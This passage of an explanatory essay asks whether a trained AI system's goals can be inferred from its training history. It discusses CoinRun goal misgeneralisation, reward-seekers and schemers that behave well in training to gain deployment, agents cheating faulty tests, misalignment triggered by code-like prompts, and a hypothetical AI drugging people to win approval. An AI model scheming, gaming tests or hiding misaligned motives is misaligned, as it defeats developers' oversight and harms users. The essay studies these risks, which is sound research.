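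The objection also has less force against some newer systems. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss models that control robots and learn from images, language and actions. If training strengthens a state because that state helped a robot pick up a cup, the success depended on what happened to the cup, not on whether anyone approved of a text. But attaching a camera or a robot to a language model isn't enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the model's states gain no new content if it only gives a robot instructions and nobody trains it on the results.

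### What the words mean

Grindrod considers the words a model produces rather than its activations, and judges them by theories of linguistic meaning, not mental content. One such theory of meaning is Gareth Evans's account of names, on which someone can use the name of a person she has never met because others in her community know that person. Another is Millikan's theory of the functions of words.

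A language model, like the child in Lyon who learns "chien", would have produced a different word for dogs if the people it learned from had used one. By Millikan's definition, the model's word "dog" is therefore a reproduction of earlier uses and has the same function, whatever happens inside the network.

This is a fairly convincing account of what the outputs mean, but it gives no content to the model's internal states. A fortune-telling machine can print "You will meet a stranger", and the sentence has its usual English meaning, although nothing in the machine represents strangers. Coelho Mollo and Millière instead argue first that some activations are about the world, and then that the outputs have meaning because those activations help to cause them. The words could have a public meaning even if this argument failed.

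In the Kraków case, the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" is false once the capital has moved, even if a purely pre-trained model produced it. On Millikan's view, such sentences have the function of producing true beliefs in hearers, and this one no longer does. But if the model's task was only to produce likely text, it may have performed that task perfectly.

The meaning of the words may also be a poor guide to the content of the activations that produce them. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that this content could be partly or wholly "alien", because a model's training differs so much from an animal's history. Activations might track features that are useful for prediction or reward but don't correspond to any human concept. For example, a state that helps produce the word "dog" might respond to a mixture of animals, turns of phrase and kinds of document, because that mixture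 was useful for predicting the next token. The state could then have the function of tracking this mixture, even though the word "dog" is about dogs.

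## Can a trained system's goals be read off its training history?

A state that only helps a model predict the word "dog" does little harm if it tracks some odd mixture of animals and turns of phrase. What a system's states are about matters more when they guide its actions, because the system may be very good at achieving the wrong goal. Developers have a much better record of a system's training than biologists have of the zebra's evolution. They often know every reward the system received and the exact rule used to calculate it, so they might hope to work out the system's goals from this record.

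Some systems may not have goals. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that a language model has desires only if its behaviour is stable enough to be best explained as pursuing a goal. It describes the evidence as of 2024, which came from games, as suggestive but not decisive. Agents that play a simple video game are easier to study, because researchers control everything the agents encounter and can reward just one thing.

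### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play it. Touching the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the level, and nothing else earned a reward. The levels varied a lot, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

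The researchers then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in new conditions but seems to pursue something other than what earned it rewards in training.

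*CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. With the coin in a random place, this agent got it in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin ran into it by accident in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find it wherever it was placed.

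The reward rule was the same in all these experiments, so predicting which agents would run past the coin also required knowing what the levels were like. In the original training, no level distinguished going for the coin from going to the end, just as nothing distinguished flies from dark specks in Fodor's simplified case of the frog.

### The right goal or another one?

If "fix" means "constitute", the agent's goal depends on its training history, but theories of content differ on which goal that history gives it.

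To interpret the inner state that sends the agent to the right, Millikan would ask what explains the past success of acting on it. Going right earned a reward only because the coin was there, and reaching the wall of a level without a coin would have earned nothing. On this account, the state means something like "the coin is that way, so go there". When the researchers move the coin, the agent still has the correct goal but is mistaken about where the coin is, much like a frog that snaps at a pellet.

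Neander would ask what the system was sensitive to. Her theory covers only perception, but we can extend the reasoning to states that set an agent's course. If the agent would have moved right whether or not there was a coin, training didn't favour it for responding to coins. Its state then represents the end of the level, or just a direction. The agent achieves that goal when it runs past the coin, so it hasn't made a mistake.

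Both theories fit everything the agent does, so we can't choose between them by moving the coin again. But it is odd to describe the agent as mistaken about where the coin is. Someone who wants a coin and wrongly believes it is at the end of a corridor will stop when she sees it on the floor beside her, whereas the agent runs past a coin in full view. Millikan could reply that the frog never learns not to snap at pellets either. That is fair, but it means an agent can have the "right goal" and still not do what its designers wanted, even when it can see the relevant facts. "Another goal" is the more useful description for anyone who wants to know what the agent will do.

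In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents usually went to the gem (in 89 per cent of 102 trials). Even Millikan's theory doesn't seem to determine whether this was a mistake. In CoinRun, the coin earned the reward and the wall didn't, but in the maze every object that earned a reward was both yellow and a line.

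CoinRun has a further complication, because its training method has two components. The *actor* chooses the moves, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to adjust the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor went straight through the wall all 114 times it got there.

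The rule rewarded reaching the coin, the critic gave its highest estimates next to the wall, and the actor went right. If selection fixes the agent's goal, we need to know whether the rule or the critic's estimates did the relevant selecting. The kimu, who enjoyed the sight of red but survived because they avoided the snorf, raised the same difficulty.

Langosco and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining goals in terms of present behaviour. An agent is pursuing some goal if, on average,

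p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Here τ is the path the system takes. The left side is the probability of that path if the system is an agent pursuing one of a range of possible rewards, and the right side is its probability if the system is a "device" that follows some fixed rule. In a trial on a small grid, a path that led reliably to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with 0.07 for an incompetent path.

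This is close to Dennett's view that a system has a goal if we can best predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. On his view, the training history determines only which goal the designers intended. The term "goal misgeneralisation" fits this view better than Millikan's, because on hers the CoinRun agent hasn't acquired a wrong goal.

### What does evolution predict about training?

People are the best-known example of a gap between what selection favoured and what its products want. In an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines creatures that care only about their genetic fitness. They eat because they have worked out that food helps them reproduce, and they wouldn't bother with sex with birth control. Like Papineau's super-brains, these creatures are very different from us.

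Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this gap in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to argue that we can't predict what a powerful AI would want. The economist Robin Hanson (2025), summarising the argument in his review *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, writes that knowing a mind came from natural selection or training tells us little about what it will want in other conditions. It would have been very hard to predict, for example, that people would like ice cream or the sweetener sucralose.

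AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* applies this to AI. Developers can't directly give a system the desire to help people, so they reward an outward sign of helpfulness, such as people's approval. A system with more power than it had in training might then drug people to make them express happiness. Or it might have acquired a strange preference with as little connection to human wellbeing as sucralose has to sugar.

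Liking sucralose, like running past the coin, can be described in two ways. Either people want energy and mistake sucralose for a source of it, or they want sweetness and get it. The second seems better, since many people choose sucralose because they know it contains almost no energy.

The human case shows that long and intense selection for one thing can produce a mind that wants something else. Langosco and colleagues found a small-scale version of this in trained agents. They trained the agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and rewarded them only for opening chests. Each chest opened used up a key. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys had helped the agents open chests during training, just as eating had helped our ancestors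 have descendants.

The human case less clearly supports the stronger claim that a mind's history reveals *little* about what it wants. People want food, sex, children and the respect of others, all of which plausibly helped their ancestors to reproduce. Someone who knew our ancestors' lives in detail couldn't have predicted sucralose, but might well have predicted that people would like sweet things. So history may narrow the possible goals quite a lot without showing which of them a system has or how it will pursue them in new conditions.

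Critics also argue that evolution is too different from training to tell us much about it. In 2023, Quintin Pope made this argument about AI systems' abilities rather than their goals, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* He was disputing the prediction of a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly grow much faster than its training alone could make them grow, as human abilities did once people had culture. Pope argues that human abilities grew this way for reasons specific to evolution. According to *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, a critical reply, his explanation is that individuals learn a great deal in their lifetimes, and almost all of it used to die with them until culture allowed each generation to keep part of what the last had learned. A commenter on that reply adds that even where evolution and AI development share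 causes, these causes play different roles in the two processes, so we can't carry conclusions over from one to the other.

The same sort of difference matters for goals. Natural selection shaped people's desires indirectly, by favouring genes that build brains, which then learned what to want from their own rewards and from other people. A woman who likes ice cream has usually eaten some and enjoyed it, so her liking came from her own learning as well as from evolution. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the network whose goals we want to know about. Developers can also add examples that distinguish the goal they want from its rivals, as a few levels with a moved coin did, but only for rivals they have thought of.

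These differences seem large enough to make the human case weak evidence about how *often* training will produce unintended goals. CoinRun is better evidence that such goals can arise, because it involves actual training. It also shows a condition under which the problem shrinks.

### Does a system want its rewards?

Some people expect powerful AI systems to pursue reward itself. Others argue that this confuses what shapes a system with what the system is trying to get. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the program changes each weight w after an action a by

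Δw = η R ∂ln π(a)/∂w

π(a) is the probability that the system gave to the action it took, R is the reward that followed, and η is again the step size. The reward only multiplies the change to the weights. After a reward of 10, the program makes the action more likely, and after a reward of 0 it does not change the weights. The formula does not require the system to represent R, let alone want it to be high.

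*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) summarises this view as the claim that reward "chisels" patterns of thought into a system. In an example taken from the researcher Alex Turner, a robot rewarded for picking up trash may acquire a pattern that makes it grab whatever looks like trash in the middle of its visual field. The pattern is about trash, even though the rewards explain why the robot has it.

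Teleosemantics leads to the same conclusion. Just as a desire for food is not a desire for descendants, a state that training favoured because it led the system to pick up trash has a function that concerns trash, not the number the program used to update the weights.

However, the argument shows only that a system *need not* want reward. If a system can recognise how its trainers will score an answer, a pattern that makes it aim for high scores may receive at least as much reward as one that makes it aim for good answers. The program would then strengthen that pattern too, by the same formula.

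### Motives that earn the same rewards

Mallen and Shlegeris use this idea to compare the motives that training might produce. They expect a system to acquire the patterns that increase their own influence through the behaviour they cause. They define a "motivation" as a pattern that favours actions expected to bring about a certain result. They use the term to help predict what a system will do, without implying that any part of the network looks like a desire.

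In their main example, a coding agent earns rewards for passing tests and for pleasing a second model that scores its work. At least three kinds of motive could lead it to earn the highest possible reward:

- A *reward-seeker* wants high rewards, or something closely tied to them.
- A *schemer* has some long-term aim, such as making as many paperclips as possible. It does well in training because developers will then deploy it, which will give it more power to pursue that aim.
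- A *kludge* is a bundle of narrower motives, such as passing tests, flattering the scorer and closing every bracket.

The motive the developers intended may do worse than all of these. If a test is faulty and accepts only a wrong answer, an agent that wants only to write correct code will fail it, and training will push against that motive.

Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian reasoning. Roughly, the chance that a system ends up with a motive depends on how likely that motive was before selection and how strongly training favoured it:

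chance of motive ∝ prior × strength of selection

If several motives earn exactly the same rewards, their relative probabilities after training depend only on their priors. A motive with twice the prior of another is still twice as likely after training, so even a complete record of the rewards can't help us choose between them. The prior could depend on what the model learned in pre-training, how simple the motive is, or how quickly the system can act on it, all of which are hard to quantify. There are far more possible long-term aims than ways of seeking reward, which favours schemers, but a preference for fast reasoning favours the other two.

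Faulty tests raise another difficulty, which Mallen and Shlegeris mention in a footnote. Suppose the agent learns to write the wrong answer that a faulty test requires. Training may have made it want to pass tests by any means, or it may still want to do what the developers want but falsely believe that they want this answer. This is like the choice between "another goal" and "the right goal and a mistake" in CoinRun. But here an experiment could help, in which we convincingly tell the agent that the developers don't want such answers. If it stops giving them, the second explanation is more likely.

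The model leaves out a good deal, including how patterns that a system acquires early can affect what it tries later. For instance, an agent that gets caught cheating a few times may never try a subtler way to cheat, even if it would have earned more reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post from 2026, adds that reflection may turn out to be the main influence on AI motives, and that culture rather than ancestral selection explains a huge amount of human motivation. AI systems that share a memory could likewise acquire motives from what other copies have written there, which a record of how developers trained the weights wouldn't include.

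### The same answers under different instructions

Motives could also differ because of the instructions that accompany the training examples. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on simple maths questions with correct answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. The trained model used Spanish and capitals even on unrelated questions. They then repeated the training on the same questions and answers, but with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each question. When they tested the resulting model without the instruction, it almost never used Spanish but still often used capitals.

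Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. The pressure to raise a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9, then 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.1.

The technique also works on bad behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, another paper with the same main title, trained a small model on programs that pass a visible test by cheating and fail on other inputs. If the training prompts asked for such programs, the model cheated less when it was later given ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions, it wrote more correct programs than before training, although every program in the training data cheated. But small changes of wording can matter.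 In an experiment on flattery, an instruction to behave as if the user's solution was correct became much less effective when the researchers changed "behave" to "respond".

A selection theory can partly explain these results. Training without the instruction favours cheating on programming tasks, while training with it favours cheating *when asked to*, so the histories differ even though the answers are identical. Inferring a system's goals from its training therefore requires knowing what the system was responding to as well as which responses the training favoured.

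They also need to know what the system had already learned. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the explicit instruction to speak Spanish. A similar attempt with a character called Alice, who used capitals, worked less well. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a comparable effect in reinforcement learning. Without any intervention, the rewards made a model misbehave almost as much as the tests could measure, even on unfamiliar kinds of question. After one kind of preparatory training, the same reinforcement learning left misbehaviour close to zero on both familiar and unfamiliar questions in every run. Preparatory texts on irrelevant subjects, such as baking, didn't reliably stop the misbehaviour from spreading.

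### Characters from human text

One explanation of these effects is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people and characters, and fine-tuning makes some of them more likely to appear. The helpful assistant that most users meet would be one such character. If so, fine-tuning mostly selects among characters that came from human culture, rather than building goals from nothing.

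*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from earlier work in which the training data included 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as "Wagner" for the favourite composer. These questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format, and the researchers mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the unusual format, the trained model gave its name as Hitler in 31 per cent of cases. It also produced harmful or hostile answers to 11 per cent of a set of general questions.

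A calculation with made-up numbers shows how harmless answers could have this effect. Suppose Hitler would be 1.5 times as likely as the usual assistant to give each of the 90 answers. He would then be 1.5⁹⁰, or about 7 × 10¹⁵, times as likely to give all of them. Even if the odds started at a billion to one against Hitler, they would end at about seven million to one in his favour. Fine-tuning isn't literally this kind of reasoning, and the real model claimed to be Hitler only some of the time. But the calculation shows why a model might acquire a whole character from evidence about that character's tastes.

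In the terms used for the polar bear's coat, there was selection *for* answers like "Wagner" but only selection *of* the hostility that came with them. No example rewarded hostility, so this stage of training didn't make hostility a function of the model. Yet the hostility is what we would most want to know about the model's motives. An engineer who checked the 90 examples one at a time for harmful behaviour could easily miss it.

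Tan and colleagues similarly found that training a model to express odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, made it give more harmful answers to unrelated questions. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect, as it did when the training data contained insecure programs. They suggest that without the instruction, the model treats the odd answers as a sign of malice and moves away from the helpful character.

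These results support the proposal but don't establish it. They show that traits which go together in human text also tend to go together after fine-tuning. This could happen because a model switches between whole characters, or merely because it learned which traits usually occur together. The results also don't show that any character wants anything when the model isn't producing text in that role.

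### What later training leaves in place

Developers often try to correct a model by training it further on good examples. If its goals depended only on the final phase of training, we could ignore what came before. To test this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure programs, which made it misbehave on many unrelated subjects. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers, after which it passed the standard tests almost perfectly. But when the prompt asked for answers in a format resembling computer code, harmful answers were about ten times as common, though still only 0.41 per cent of the total.

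Mixing good and bad examples in a single phase produced a much larger effect. When 20 per cent of the training examples were insecure programs, the model gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary prompts, but 22.3 per cent of its answers were harmful when the prompt used the code format. In another experiment, 20 per cent of the examples were fish recipes that included poison, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model then gave no harmful answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were harmful.

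Networks that behave almost identically can also differ internally. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) reports an experiment with 20 pairs of small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started with the same weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 before 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then received identical further training on all ten digits, for up to 10,000 updates.

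Sixteen pairs came to match in behaviour, meaning that both networks were at least 97 per cent accurate and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Mutlu compared their activations using a score that is 0 if two networks represent the images in the same way (apart from differences such as overall scale) and rises as their representations diverge. The matched pairs still had an average score of 0.139. They also gave different answers for 3 per cent of the images, so their behaviour wasn't quite the same. In a separate experiment, five pairs received 50,000 shared updates, and their average score was 0.190 at the end and showed no sign of falling to 0.

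This is evidence that networks can have different internal states even if they had the same final phase of training or have the same accuracy. But Mutlu measured representations of digits, not goals, in networks far smaller than a language model. The difference may also matter little, because a simple program, given enough examples, could identify the digits from either network's activations about equally well. And the score shows only that two networks differ, so it can't be used to tell from one network alone which digits it learned first.

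### What records can show, and what needs testing

We can still learn a lot about a system's possible goals from its training records. A goal is less likely if pursuing it would often have lost the system rewards. For instance, we can be fairly sure that the CoinRun agent doesn't aim to stay at the left of the level. This evidence is weaker for a schemer, which would behave well in training whatever its ultimate goals were.

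Records are also useful for finding goals that training failed to distinguish, even when they can't settle which one the system has. A list of the CoinRun levels would have shown that the coin was always next to the wall, and so suggested moving it. Similarly, anyone who knew that a model's training data included insecure programs would have a reason to test it with prompts that look like code. The standard tests in Dubiński's experiments missed the problem because they didn't use such cues.

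To choose among the remaining goals, we need to put the system in situations where they lead to different actions. The permeable wall did this for two explanations of the CoinRun agent's behaviour. For language models, Mallen and Shlegeris discuss "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, even if this reveals its motive. A system that mainly wants to be deployed should refuse, but so should one with the intended motive, so the test can't distinguish them. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* warns that training may improve a model's results on safety tests without changing its underlying motives.

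That is the best reason to look inside the system as well. Researchers could find a state that seems to represent what the system is aiming at, change it, and see whether the system changes course, as they did with Othello-GPT's representation of the board. If editing the state that seems to represent the coin's position made no difference to where the agent ran, but editing the one for the wall's position did, this would be good evidence that the agent was heading for the wall. This would be harder with a schemer's long-term aim, because researchers would first have to find a state that may have had no distinctive effect on what the system did in training.
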